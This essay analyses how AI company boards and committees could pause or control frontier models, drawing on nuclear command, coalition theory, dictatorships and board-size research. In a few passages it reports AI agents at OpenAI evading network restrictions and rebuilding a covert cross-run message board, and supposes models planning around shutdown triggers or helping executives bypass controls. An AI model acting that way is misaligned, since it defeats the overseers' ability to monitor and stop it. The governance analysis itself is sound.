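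Critics reply that one person may be mistaken, ill or irrational. In November 1979 a training exercise loaded into American warning computers looked like a large Soviet attack. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order. If so, he added a second person to the decision without legal authority.

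Lack of time is also a much weaker argument if the United States is striking first, because no missile is on its way. Reformers have focused on first strikes. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed requiring Congress to declare war before any such strike. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that the defence secretary should certify that an order is valid and the attorney general should certify that it is lawful.

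Suppose, for illustration, that the president and a second official each have a 5% chance of being unreachable, and that each would approve a launch in 1% of false alarms. Requiring both to approve would reduce mistaken launches from 1% to 0.01% of false alarms, but would raise the chance that a needed order cannot be given from 5% to 9.75%. If any one of three designated officials could serve as the second person, that chance would fall to 5.01%, and mistaken launches would rise only to 0.03% of false alarms.

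These figures leave out the time that a second approval takes. They also assume that the two people judge independently, which is doubtful when both see the same false warning. A president who can dismiss the second official might also appoint a more compliant replacement.

Russia is sometimes cited as a country that already requires more than one person to order a nuclear launch, but it is weak evidence for either side of the American debate. Three officials reportedly have briefcases linked to the command system: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. According to some accounts, the president needs at least one of the other two. According to others, their briefcases are backups or a way of passing on the order. Under Russia's published doctrine, the president takes the decision, but nothing public shows whether the president could technically do so alone.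 Even if the president does need one of the other two, the effective number might still be one, because the president appoints them both.

AI differs from nuclear command in an important way, because the urgent act is usually stopping the system, which a company can normally undo, rather than launching a weapon, which nobody can undo.

### Five to release, two to pause

A company can therefore require more votes to release a model than to pause it. Suppose five of a board's seven directors must approve a release, and any two can then pause the model for 14 days. Three directors can prevent the release by voting against it. If only two oppose it, the release goes ahead, but they can still pause the model quickly if it turns out to be dangerous.

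To see why two might be a sensible number, suppose that in any month each director has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of mistaking a safe model for a dangerous one.

| Directors needed to pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 98% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 71% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.0006% |

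If stopping took five votes, as release does, the board would leave a dangerous model running more often than not. If one vote were enough, the board would pause a safe model almost every third month. If two votes were required, needless pauses would take up about seven and a half days a year on average. These figures again assume that the directors judge independently.

Before a rocket launch, NASA's flight controllers answer "go" or "no-go" in turn, and a single "no-go" delays the launch. This rule works well for a rocket on the ground, where a delay usually does little harm, but less well for a model already serving millions of customers.

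The low number also makes the pause easier to capture. If each director has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are is 4.4%, about 7,000 times the chance that at least five are. A rival could bribe two directors to interrupt a competitor's busiest week. The two could also bet against the company's shares before a pause, or threaten one to win concessions on something unrelated to safety. A company can accept this risk only because a pause is temporary.

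If the model stays off after the fourteenth day until five directors vote to restart it, any three can make a short pause permanent. If it restarts automatically, two directors might pause it again. Under a better rule, the model would restart unless a majority of four, or an outside body, extends the pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that AI companies have a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal.

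The board would still need a limit on repeated pauses. If every pair of directors could call one a year, the 21 possible pairs could keep the model off for 294 days, and three allies could keep it off for 42. If each director could join only one pause a year, the whole board could call at most three pauses, totaling 42 days, and three allies could call only one, lasting 14 days. However, two directors who had used their pause could not respond to a second emergency. The board could restore their right to call a pause if an independent review found that they had good reason for the first.

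Directors may also be too timid. A director who pauses a profitable model and turns out to be wrong could lose their seat. Any worker at a Toyota plant can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for people who challenge decisions at AI companies. It should cover a director who makes an honest mistake, but not one who took a bribe.

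A pause cannot recall model weights once they are published, so the two dissenters need a chance to intervene before publication. For example, the rules could require a 14-day wait between the vote and publication, during which any two directors can demand an outside review.

### When stopping does harm

A pause can do more harm once people depend on the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If a model directs ambulances, a sudden stop could kill people. If it defends a power grid against hackers, an attacker might try to trigger the pause just before striking. As this dependence grew, the directors would become more reluctant to use their power to stop the model, even though that power would be formally unchanged.

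A company can prepare for this by making a pause less drastic. Two directors might be able to block new customers, freeze updates, or return everyone to an older model known to be reliable. Cutting off hospitals and power companies could require four votes and a ready replacement. Requiring four votes would be a mistake if the model itself were attacking the hospitals, so the rule needs an exception for a system that is causing serious harm, and someone who can apply it has to be on duty.

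Some dangers may develop too quickly for even two people to respond. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. An AI company could similarly have a model disconnected automatically if it tries to copy its own weights or enter a forbidden network. Nobody would need to vote during the emergency, because people would have chosen the trigger beforehand. But Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an AI system might read such a check and plan around it.

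### A stop that someone has tested

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control exists only if somebody can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what was done. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. If each of the four abilities works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four will work only 66% of the time.

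The paper recounts a 2026 incident at OpenAI that shows how the first and last can fail. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to be separate. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped their message board. The agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A rule that any two directors can pause a model would not have helped in May, because nobody yet knew there was a reason to use it.

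The paper recommends that companies publish who can stop a system, when the arrangement took effect, and a number outsiders can check. It also recommends that they show someone has used or tested the stop under independent observation, or admit that this has not happened. It describes authority that has not been used or tested in this way as "a claim, not a fact". Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

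Most of the paper's support comes from 50 comparisons of this kind. The paper acknowledges that they do not prove the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions. But the demand for a test does not depend on the comparisons, because an untried procedure can fail for ordinary reasons, such as an outdated phone number or a forgotten copy of the model.

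To test the board of seven, two directors could order a pause on a day the staff do not expect. Outside observers would time how long it takes for all the machines to stop, look for copies still running elsewhere, and check that the replacement works and that the company can restore the original. They would repeat the test with one seat vacant and another director out of reach. OpenAI's safety committee, which has the power to halt a release, could run the same kind of test and publish how long the halt took.

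## Does control stay with the people it was given to?

A drill can show that any two directors are able to stop a model today, but not who the directors will be in five years or whether they will still make their own decisions. Groups that share power sometimes shrink, and sometimes one member comes to decide everything even though the group stays the same size.

### When a group can expel its own members

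Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006, revised in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*) models a ruling group whose members cannot make binding promises. Any faction with more than half the group's power can expel the rest, who lose everything and never return. The survivors divide the benefits in proportion to their power, so each member wants the smallest possible group that still includes them. Members also consider what would happen after an expulsion.

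Suppose the members have almost, but not exactly, equal power. A single ruler is secure because there is nobody else to expel them. A group of two collapses because the slightly stronger member has more than half the power and expels the other. A group of three survives because, although any two could expel the third, the weaker of the two would then be expelled and so refuses to take part.

In a group of four, three members have about 75% of the power and can expel the fourth without worrying about their own places, because a group of three is safe. Three members can also expel the rest of a group of five, where they have about 60% of the power, and the strongest three can do the same in a group of six, where they have just over half. In a group of seven, three members have only about 43%, which is too little. A faction of four, five or six would be strong enough, but it would then shrink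 to three, so the members who would lose their places refuse to join it.

Seven is therefore self-enforcing. If a group of k members is self-enforcing, the next self-enforcing size is 2k + 1, so the sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. A group of any other size shrinks to the next smaller size in this sequence. For example, if one member of a group of seven dies, the group shrinks from six to three.

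In this model, being strong can get a person expelled. Suppose four people have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The first three together have 12 of the 22 units, enough to expel the fourth. He cannot save himself by offering an alliance to one or two of them, because he would have more than half the power in any such group and could then expel his allies.

The 2008 paper also covers supermajorities. If expulsion takes more than a share α of the group's power, each self-enforcing size k leads to the next by

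next size = ⌊k / α⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With α at one half, this gives 2k + 1 again.

| Share of power needed to expel | Self-enforcing sizes up to 20 |
|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 1, 3, 7, 15 |
| More than 2/3 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17 |
| More than 3/4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 19 |

A higher threshold usually means that fewer members are expelled. A group of six shrinks to three under a simple majority, to four under a two-thirds rule and to five under a three-quarters rule. But a two-thirds rule makes a group of three less stable than a simple majority does. Neither member of a pair can expel the other under a two-thirds rule, so the strongest two, who together have slightly more than two-thirds of the power, can safely expel the third.

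### Why three and seven are not a recipe

These sizes depend on the members having nearly equal power. If one of three members gains more power than the other two combined, the group becomes a dictatorship. Anyone who used the model to design a board of seven would also have to keep all seven seats filled and the directors about equally powerful for as long as the board existed.

The model also leaves out courts. A director whom colleagues expel unlawfully can sue, and the other directors know it. The model better describes people who share power informally, such as founders who settle matters among themselves before a board meeting. Real groups also don't always shrink when they expel someone. In 1978 Augusto Pinochet forced the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, out of Chile's four-man junta, but another general, Fernando Matthei, took his seat. Ten years later Matthei told reporters that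 Pinochet had lost a referendum on staying in power, before the government admitted it.

Acemoglu and colleagues drew one testable prediction from their first version, that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Even if they are, that may be because many countries have an army, a navy and an air force. Argentina's 1976 junta had one member from each.

A different model reaches similar numbers. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) deals with groups that use their own voting rule to decide whether to replace that rule. Under one set of assumptions, in which ties leave the existing rule in place, only three kinds of rule always survive:

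- One person decides.
- Any two of three people decide.
- One particular person decides, with the agreement of at least one other.

A voting rule that sometimes needs three or more people to agree, such as 4-of-7, can lose a vote on whether to change it. This is a good reason to require outside consent before a board changes its own voting rule.

In both models, however, a single ruler is the most stable arrangement, and stability is valuable only if the original group was a good one.

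### How rulers fell, and how some became unremovable

Most dictators who lose power by force or threat lose it to people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
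| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The figures show how much most dictators have had to fear from their colleagues. They count individual leaders rather than ruling groups, so they can't show whether groups of seven outlast groups of six. They also exclude leaders who died naturally in office or left through an election, a hereditary succession or a vote by a ruling body.

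Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still remove them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. Established autocrats tend to lose power in other ways. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and a stroke killed Joseph Stalin.

A ruler can pass from the first kind to the second because rebellion is risky. Imagine an ally whose position is worth 100. The ruler takes away 15% of it. A rebellion would have an 80% chance of restoring the full 100 and a 20% chance of leaving the ally with nothing, so it is worth 80 on average. The ally still has 85, and gives in. When the ruler takes another 15%, the ally has about 72 left, and a rebellion to recover the 85 is worth only 68. After five rounds the ally has lost more than half of the original position, though no single round's loss was worth rebelling over. An ally who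 foresaw all five rounds would do better to rebel at the start, but only if enough other allies foresaw them too.

More allies do not necessarily mean more resistance. Suppose any one of n members could stop a power grab by speaking out, and that doing so costs the speaker 20% of what every member gains if somebody does. Each hopes that someone else will. If q is each member's chance of staying silent, speaking and staying silent are equally attractive when

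qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2.

The chance that nobody speaks is then qⁿ, which is about 9% in a group of three, 15% in a group of seven and 18% in a group of fifteen. A group can avoid this by giving one named member the duty to object, or by holding regular secret ballots so that nobody has to go first.

The Soviet Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had seven full members after Lenin's death in 1924, which is one of the stable sizes in the model. Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev had already formed an alliance against Trotsky, who was more famous than any of them. The alliance broke up in 1925. By the end of 1930 Stalin had forced the other six members out of the Politburo, and by the end of 1940 all six were dead, four by execution, one by suicide and one by assassination. The seven had equal votes, but their power was becoming steadily less equal because Stalin, who had run the party's secretariat since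 1922, had great influence over who got which post.

Other dictators have also begun with appointments. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda traced how 466 dictators gathered power between 1950 and 2010, using eight signs such as creating a loyal security force or reducing the ruling party's committee to a rubber stamp. In government and party affairs, giving posts to loyal people was by far the most common first move. It came first for 166 dictators, 83% of whom did it in their first year.

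Purges usually came later. Only seven dictators began their takeover of the armed forces with a purge alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. The 29 who purged the military as a second step, typically about six years into their rule, lasted 16 years on average. Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay began appointing loyalists in his third year but did not fully control his party until his thirteenth. These averages do not prove that waiting keeps dictators in power, since only dictators who had already survived for some time could take a second step.

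Giving colleagues the power to remove a leader can also provoke the leader into weakening them. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimated each leader's risk of a revolution and of a coup from facts such as the leader's health. They argue that leaders share power more widely when the public is the greater threat, and with fewer people when insiders are. If the same holds in companies, a chief executive is most likely to try to change a board's membership when the board is most likely to dismiss him.

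Dictators commonly hire loyalists for jobs that require competence, according to *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on such regimes. An AI company that chose its head of safety for loyalty rather than competence would be easier for one person to control and would also make more mistakes.

### Groups that stayed collective

Of the 466 dictators, 93 made none of the moves that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda looked for. Most of the 93 did not stay in power long, but one of them, Leonid Brezhnev, led the Soviet Union for 18 years. When his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, they agreed that nobody should again be both party leader and head of government. Brezhnev became party leader and Alexei Kosygin became head of government, and different people held the two posts until Brezhnev died in 1982.

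Power was more concentrated than the data suggest. Brezhnev pushed out several rivals and in 1977 replaced one of them as head of state. Also, only some of the Politburo's members really made the decisions. In December 1979 a handful of them chose to invade Afghanistan, and some of the others signed the decision afterwards.

China's leaders shared power under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, with regular meetings, consensus decisions and a limit of two five-year terms for the president and premier. Svolik argues that such rules help because they make a leader's violations easy to see, but that they hold only if colleagues can punish the leader for breaking them. In his account, the rules constrained Jiang and Hu because each led one of two evenly matched coalitions, whereas Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping were too powerful for any committee to constrain. He was writing before Xi Jinping consolidated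 power. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to two to abolish the limit on presidential terms.

China is part of a wider trend toward personalist dictatorship, in which one person dominates. CNAS (2021), an American research institute, reports that such regimes made up 23% of autocracies in 1988 and have become more common since. It lists post-Mao China, Laos and Vietnam as examples of collective leadership, along with the former juntas of Argentina, Brazil and Nigeria.

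The Swiss Federal Council has lasted far longer than any of these. It has governed with seven members since 1848, and a different member usually becomes president each year. Seven is again one of the model's stable sizes, but the model isn't needed to explain the council's stability, because parliament elects each member separately for a fixed term and no majority of councillors can expel a colleague. Anthropic's trustees also serve fixed terms, but they choose their own successors.

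### Buying the support of a few

Even if membership never changes, a leader may be able to buy the members' votes. Selectorate theory explains when this is worthwhile for the leader. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues distinguish the selectorate, which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the smallest set of people whose support keeps the leader in office. They argue that the larger the winning coalition, the more a leader relies on good public policy.

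Whether supporters prefer private gifts or public projects depends on how many of them share the gifts. Say a leader has 1,000 units to spend. A public project such as clean water would be worth two units to every citizen, including supporters, while private gifts would be worth 1,000 / W to each of W supporters. Ten supporters would prefer the gifts, worth 100 units each, but 10,000 supporters would prefer the water, because their gifts would be worth only 0.1 units each. The preference switches at 500 supporters, where a gift is also worth two units.

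Supporters are more loyal when the selectorate is large relative to the coalition. A supporter who defects to a challenger may not get a place in the new coalition. If the challenger picks members at random, the chance of a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, or W / S. With a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 20, that chance is 50%, so the leader has to pay supporters well to keep them. With a selectorate of 1,000, it is 1%, so the leader can keep their support cheaply and spend the rest as he likes. A leader therefore has the most freedom when a small coalition is drawn from a large selectorate.

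In an AI company with seven directors, a chief executive might need the support of only four, and could offer them shares, future jobs or private use of a model that nobody else has. Someone who depended on millions of voters would have to use the AI in ways that many of them could notice and value. Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time and service, which rules out one kind of reward.

Researchers disagree about the evidence for the theory. The original tests did not count the people in the winning coalition, but estimated its size with a five-value index built from features such as whether the regime was military and how openly it chose its leaders. Many of the same features define democracy, so it is hard to tell whether better policy comes from the size of the coalition or from democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the tests had not properly separated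 the two, and that many of the results disappeared in a corrected analysis. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied the same year with new tests in which coalition size still mattered for many outcomes.

The incentive is plausible, because bribing four people costs less than bribing four million. But coalition size is correlated with wealth, courts and a free press, so comparing countries provides little evidence about whether a board of nine would behave better than a board of five.

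### Why large organisations drift towards a few

Large groups are harder to bribe, but they have trouble acting without leaders. The sociologist Robert Michels published *Political Parties* in 1911, after studying Europe's socialist parties, especially Germany's Social Democrats. He chose them because they were committed to equality, and he reasoned that if even they came under the control of a few people, other organisations would too. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

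Thousands of members cannot negotiate or run a newspaper together, so they delegate the work. Control can then shift to the people who do it, without anyone planning it. These leaders gain experience and contacts, and they decide what the other members hear. Most members are busy, and many are grateful to them. The leaders come to depend on their salaries and status, and begin to protect the organisation and their place in it more than its original aims.

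Delegation can reduce the number of people who decide even when every vote is honest. Take 729 members in groups of three. Each group sends a delegate who votes as the majority of the group wishes, the delegates form new groups of three, and so on for six rounds until one decision remains. Two of three people are enough at each stage, so

2⁶ = 64

members can determine the outcome if they sit in the right groups. That is less than 9% of the membership.

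Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested Michels's claim on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together. They found that the wikis tended to become more oligarchic as they grew, with early leaders holding on to authority. This is better evidence than the histories of a few famous parties, but volunteers who dislike a wiki can leave it, or copy its contents and start another, more easily than people can leave a powerful AI system behind.

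*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes the best-known exception, an American printers' union. Two parties competed for its leadership for decades, and incumbents often lost. Printers had their own clubs and local organisations where an opposition could form, and a defeated president could return to a printing job that paid fairly well. Michels's tendency is therefore not a law, but an assembly that governed AI would need similar protection against it. Its members would need ways to organise and get information without relying on its staff, and its leaders would need decent jobs to return to.

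### Mass votes that few people join

In 2009 Facebook began letting its users vote on some changes to its policies, and promised to treat the result as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In late 2012 it proposed ending these votes, and put that proposal to a vote. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88% opposed the proposal. But Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result needed about 300 million voters. Turnout was roughly 0.07%, and Facebook ended the votes.

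The company chose both the threshold and what would happen if users missed it, so the threshold had little to do with how many people cared. If its rules had instead required 30% turnout before any change could take effect, the same 668,872 votes would have left the old policy in place. A company that offers the public a vote on its AI could also write rules that let it ignore the result when turnout is low.

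Organisations that run on blockchains give votes to anyone who buys their tokens. In 2022 the analysis firm Chainalysis examined ten large ones and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 holders owned enough tokens to make a proposal. Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues studied 21 such organisations and also found voting power highly concentrated.

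Control can change hands very quickly when votes are for sale. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for the few seconds a single transaction takes. The borrower used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk and passed a proposal that emptied its funds, a loss of about $182 million. The number of other members made no difference because none of them had time to vote. Requiring owners to hold tokens for a month before voting with them would have prevented this attack, but it would not stop a buyer who was willing to wait.

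### Appointment, removal and the agenda

If one person fills the vacancies, a large body offers surprisingly little protection. Suppose a proportion t of the seats falls vacant each year at random, and the same person fills them all. After y years, that person's appointees hold on average a share of

1 − (1 − t)ʸ.

If 15% of seats fall vacant each year and one appointer fills them all, that appointer's picks will hold more than half the seats during the fifth year. This takes about as long in a body of 500 as on a board of nine, because a larger body has proportionally more vacancies to fill.

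In June 1957, seven of the 11 full members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted to remove Khrushchev. He insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could do so, and the military flew the committee's members to Moscow. Many of them owed their careers to him, so the committee kept him in office and expelled his leading opponents instead. In 1964, after he had alienated many of the same people, the committee approved his removal. Appointees can change their minds, so an appointer who wants lasting control also needs the power to dismiss them.

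The power to remove members also influences those who are never removed. If a chief executive can dismiss any of nine directors and dismisses one for voting against him, the other eight learn that they could lose their seats for doing the same. If they stop opposing him as a result, he has little reason to dismiss anyone else, and the low number of dismissals can make the board look free of conflict. Directors are safer if removing one requires a court order, a vote by an outside body or proof of misconduct.

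Whoever controls the agenda may need neither power. Imagine an assembly that has to choose between releasing a model, delaying it and cancelling it. It has three equal blocs with these preferences:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Release | Delay | Cancel |
| Cautious | Delay | Cancel | Release |
| Opposed | Cancel | Release | Delay |

The third bloc prefers cancellation, then release, because it thinks a delay would only prolong the race with rivals. In head-to-head votes, release beats delay, delay beats cancellation, and cancellation beats release, each by two blocs to one. A chair who wants a release can start with delay against cancellation. Delay wins, then loses to release. A chair who wants to cancel can start with release against delay, because release wins and then loses to cancellation. Starting with release against cancellation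 produces a delay.

The chair can therefore obtain any of the three results, whether the assembly has three members or three million, as long as voters choose what they really prefer at each stage. Letting members propose their own items, or choosing the order of votes by lot, would remove most of this advantage. A chair can also keep a question off the agenda, whatever the size of the assembly.

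### When one member no longer needs the rest

Svolik argues that the only effective check on a dictator is his allies' threat to replace him. Advanced AI could remove that threat by taking over the work of the soldiers and officials who might side with the allies. This is the central danger in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups.

The model of self-enforcing groups gives a rough idea of how much AI this would take. Let each of n members have one unit of power, and let AI that obeys only one of them add a units to that member. That person can rule alone once

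1 + a > n − 1, or a > n − 2.

In a group of three, the AI has to be worth only slightly more than one colleague. In a group of seven, it has to be worth more than five colleagues, and in a group of 15, more than 13. Larger groups therefore have some protection, but it may not last long. If the AI started out worth one colleague and its contribution doubled every year, it would pass five in the third year and 13 in the fourth.

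An AI that obeys only the group, for example by requiring signatures from four of seven keyholders, adds nothing to any one member's power. The danger arises when a committee formally controls the AI but one member directs it from day to day, because that member can use it to prepare arguments, watch colleagues or find out which of them has doubts.

AI could also help the other members notice a gradual seizure of power by searching records for unusual orders and warning the whole committee at once. But to remove a colleague who has taken control of the security systems, they would still need someone willing to obey them instead of that colleague.

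### What the change would look like inside a company

If control of an AI company shifted away from the people it was given to, the change would probably appear in the company's records before it appeared in a vote. The most useful figure is how many people would have to cooperate for the chief executive to do something the board had forbidden, such as copying the weights or running a model without its usual restrictions. If each person involved has an independent 20% chance of refusing or reporting the order, the chance that at least one does so is about 99% with 20 people and 49% with three.

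| What outsiders could record | Worrying change | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to carry out a forbidden order | The number falls and no outside approval replaces them | Ordinary automation of routine work |
| Use of unrestricted models | One office can use them without a second approval | A temporary emergency |
| Who chose the directors, safety staff and auditors | One person chose most of them | Fast growth under a long-serving leader |
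| What happens to people who object | They leave or lose responsibilities soon afterwards | Poor performance, or a better job elsewhere |
| When the board hears of major decisions | It increasingly hears afterwards | A decision that could not wait |
| Changes to quorums, terms and voting rules | Each change makes removing the leader harder | Repair of a rule that caused deadlock |

Any one of these changes could be harmless, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to automate. An innocent explanation would be much harder to find for several at once, especially if loyalists were appointed first and dismissals came years later, the order Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found among dictators. Votes are weaker evidence, because a board that never defeats its chief executive may either fear him or agree with him.

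Outside auditors could also test the controls. With the board's permission, an executive would ask for unrestricted access to a model without the required second approval. The auditors would record whether the system refused, who found out and how long that took, and whether an AI agent helped the executive get around the refusal. They would need to repeat the test after each large round of automation, since the company would keep replacing staff with AI. If the first test alerted 12 people and the third alerted only the executive's own assistant, the chief executive would need far fewer people's cooperation to get around the controls than before, even if the board still had all seven members.

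## What company boards did when their power was tested

Company boards have had the power to dismiss a chief executive for well over a century. Economists have compared thousands of boards to see whether their size matters, and official inquiries have examined a few that failed. There are now cases from AI companies too.

### Board size and company value

Most studies of board size measure a company's performance by its Tobin's Q, which is its market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A company with a Q of 2 is worth twice as much to investors as its assets would cost to replace.

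Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, compared 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Those with smaller boards had a higher Q, even after he allowed for differences in company size, industry, growth opportunities and insiders' shareholdings. In an earlier version with 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, Yermack (1994) found that Q fell as boards grew from four members to ten, and then levelled off.

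*Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells, 1998) found a similar pattern in 879 much smaller Finnish companies, whose boards had a median of three members. Profitability fell as board size rose from two members to six. One explanation is that directors on a large board find it harder to coordinate and easier to leave the work to others. The economist Michael Jensen argued that large boards also discuss managers' performance less frankly, which makes them easier for a chief executive to control.

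Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, found that Tobin's Q fell as the board grew in simple companies but rose in complex ones, which need more advice. Among companies that spend heavily on research, Q also rose with the proportion of insiders on the board. A frontier AI company is complex and research-intensive, so these results would favour a large board with many of its own executives. Such a board would know a lot about the technology but be badly placed to overrule the chief executive.

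CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (2025) describes a study by Tim Loughran, Bill McDonald and Jun Yang of more than 75,000 company-years of data from 1995 to 2022. They measured complexity by counting how often 53 words, such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives", appeared in American companies' annual reports. Larger boards were associated with a lower Q on average, but with a higher Q in companies whose accounting or organisation was complex and a lower Q in those with complex finances. An AI company with unusual subsidiaries and tens of billions of dollars in debt could belong to both groups.

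Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, do not agree either. *Number of Directors and Financial Performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1999) combined 131 samples and found that companies with larger boards did better. *Corporate boards and firm performance* (Prashar and Gupta, 2021) found the same in 148 studies from 31 countries. *Yönetim Kurulu ve Firma Özelliklerinin Firma Performansı Üzerindeki Etkisinin Meta Analiz Yöntemiyle* (Altın, 2023) found no significant effect of board size in 60 studies, although companies with more independent and more expert boards did better.

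### Why these studies cannot give the right number

Companies often choose the size of their boards for reasons that also affect performance. Suppose 100 companies each have eight directors, and board size has no effect on how well they do. Twenty get into trouble, and ten of those twenty each add two directors to help. All ten companies with ten directors are now in trouble, compared with 11% of those with eight. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that larger boards harm companies.

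Lehn, Patro and Zhao (2008), in *Determinants of the Size and Structure of Corporate Boards*, studied 82 American companies that survived from 1935 to 2000. Larger companies had larger boards, while companies with more room to grow had smaller ones. After accounting for these differences, the researchers found no robust link between board size and performance. But because the sample includes only surviving companies, it leaves out any board that ruined its company.

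German law provides a better test. Since 1976, it has required at least 12 supervisory board members at companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees, and at least 16 at larger ones. The supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives. A company with 9,900 employees should be much like one with 10,100, apart from its board. In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) compared companies on either side of the 10,000-employee threshold between 1987 and 2016.

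Companies just above the threshold had annual profit two to three percentage points of assets lower, and their Q was about 0.20 lower. For a company with assets of €10 billion, that means €200–300 million less profit a year and a market value about €2 billion lower. Jenter and colleagues also compared companies before and after the law took effect, and found that those it forced to have larger boards lost 1.3–2.0 percentage points of profitability and 0.04–0.10 of Q.

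This is the best evidence that adding directors can do harm, though the samples are small. Only 67 companies had between 7,500 and 12,500 employees, and the before-and-after comparison had 38 companies on each side. The study also compares 12 directors with 16, so it provides no evidence about whether three are better than seven. Jenter and colleagues found no sign that larger boards replaced chief executives less often, a result more directly relevant to control.

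Even a perfect study of this kind would leave out most of what matters about a dangerous AI model. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $8 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The shareholders can lose at most $500 billion, so their expected loss is $5 billion and the release leaves them $3 billion better off on average. A board that approved it would therefore raise the company's Q, even though the expected damage to society is $20 billion, which is $12 billion more than the release would earn.

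The choice of measure can also reverse the result. *The effect of the size of the board of directors* combined 80 articles on companies' social performance, such as how well they treat people other than shareholders, and found that companies with larger boards did better. Neither measure would have detected a small risk of a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

### Enron's full board and FTX's missing one

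The energy company Enron shows how far a board's reputation and a high share price can mislead. In 2000, *Chief Executive* magazine ranked Enron's board among the five best in the United States, and the company's shares reached about $90. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after admitting it had overstated its profits for years.

Enron had 15 directors in 2001. Nearly all came from outside the company, and a former dean of Stanford's business school chaired the audit committee. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the board's role concluded in July 2002 that the directors had known about many of the practices that brought Enron down and had allowed them to continue.

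The worst example was a set of partnerships run by Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer. They bought assets from Enron, so Fastow stood to gain if Enron sold too cheaply. The company's code of conduct prohibited such conflicts of interest, but the board let him go ahead. It approved the first partnership in a phone meeting that lasted about an hour and also covered a stock split and a new corporate jet.

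The directors did set up safeguards. They asked two senior executives to review each deal and told a committee to look at what Fastow was earning. The committee's chairman twice asked a company official for figures on executives' outside income, received nothing and let the matter drop. In October 2001 the board learned that Fastow had made about $45 million.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm use the money, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. John Ray, who had overseen Enron's liquidation, took over as chief executive and told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had apparently never held a board meeting.

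| What failed | Enron | FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Directors relied on executives who withheld important facts about the partnerships | There were no trustworthy accounts for a board to read |
| Independence | Some directors had consulting contracts with Enron, or worked for institutions that it gave money to | Bankman-Fried had the final say on every significant decision |
| Willingness to act | The auditor warned directors in 1999 that the accounting was high-risk, and none asked for a second opinion | An executive who complained about how Bankman-Fried ran the company had his bonus cut drastically |

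FTX needed a board, but one like Enron's would not have been enough. Five more directors at Enron would have heard the same presentations from Fastow. One director with the authority to obtain his tax returns, and the determination to use it, could have done more.

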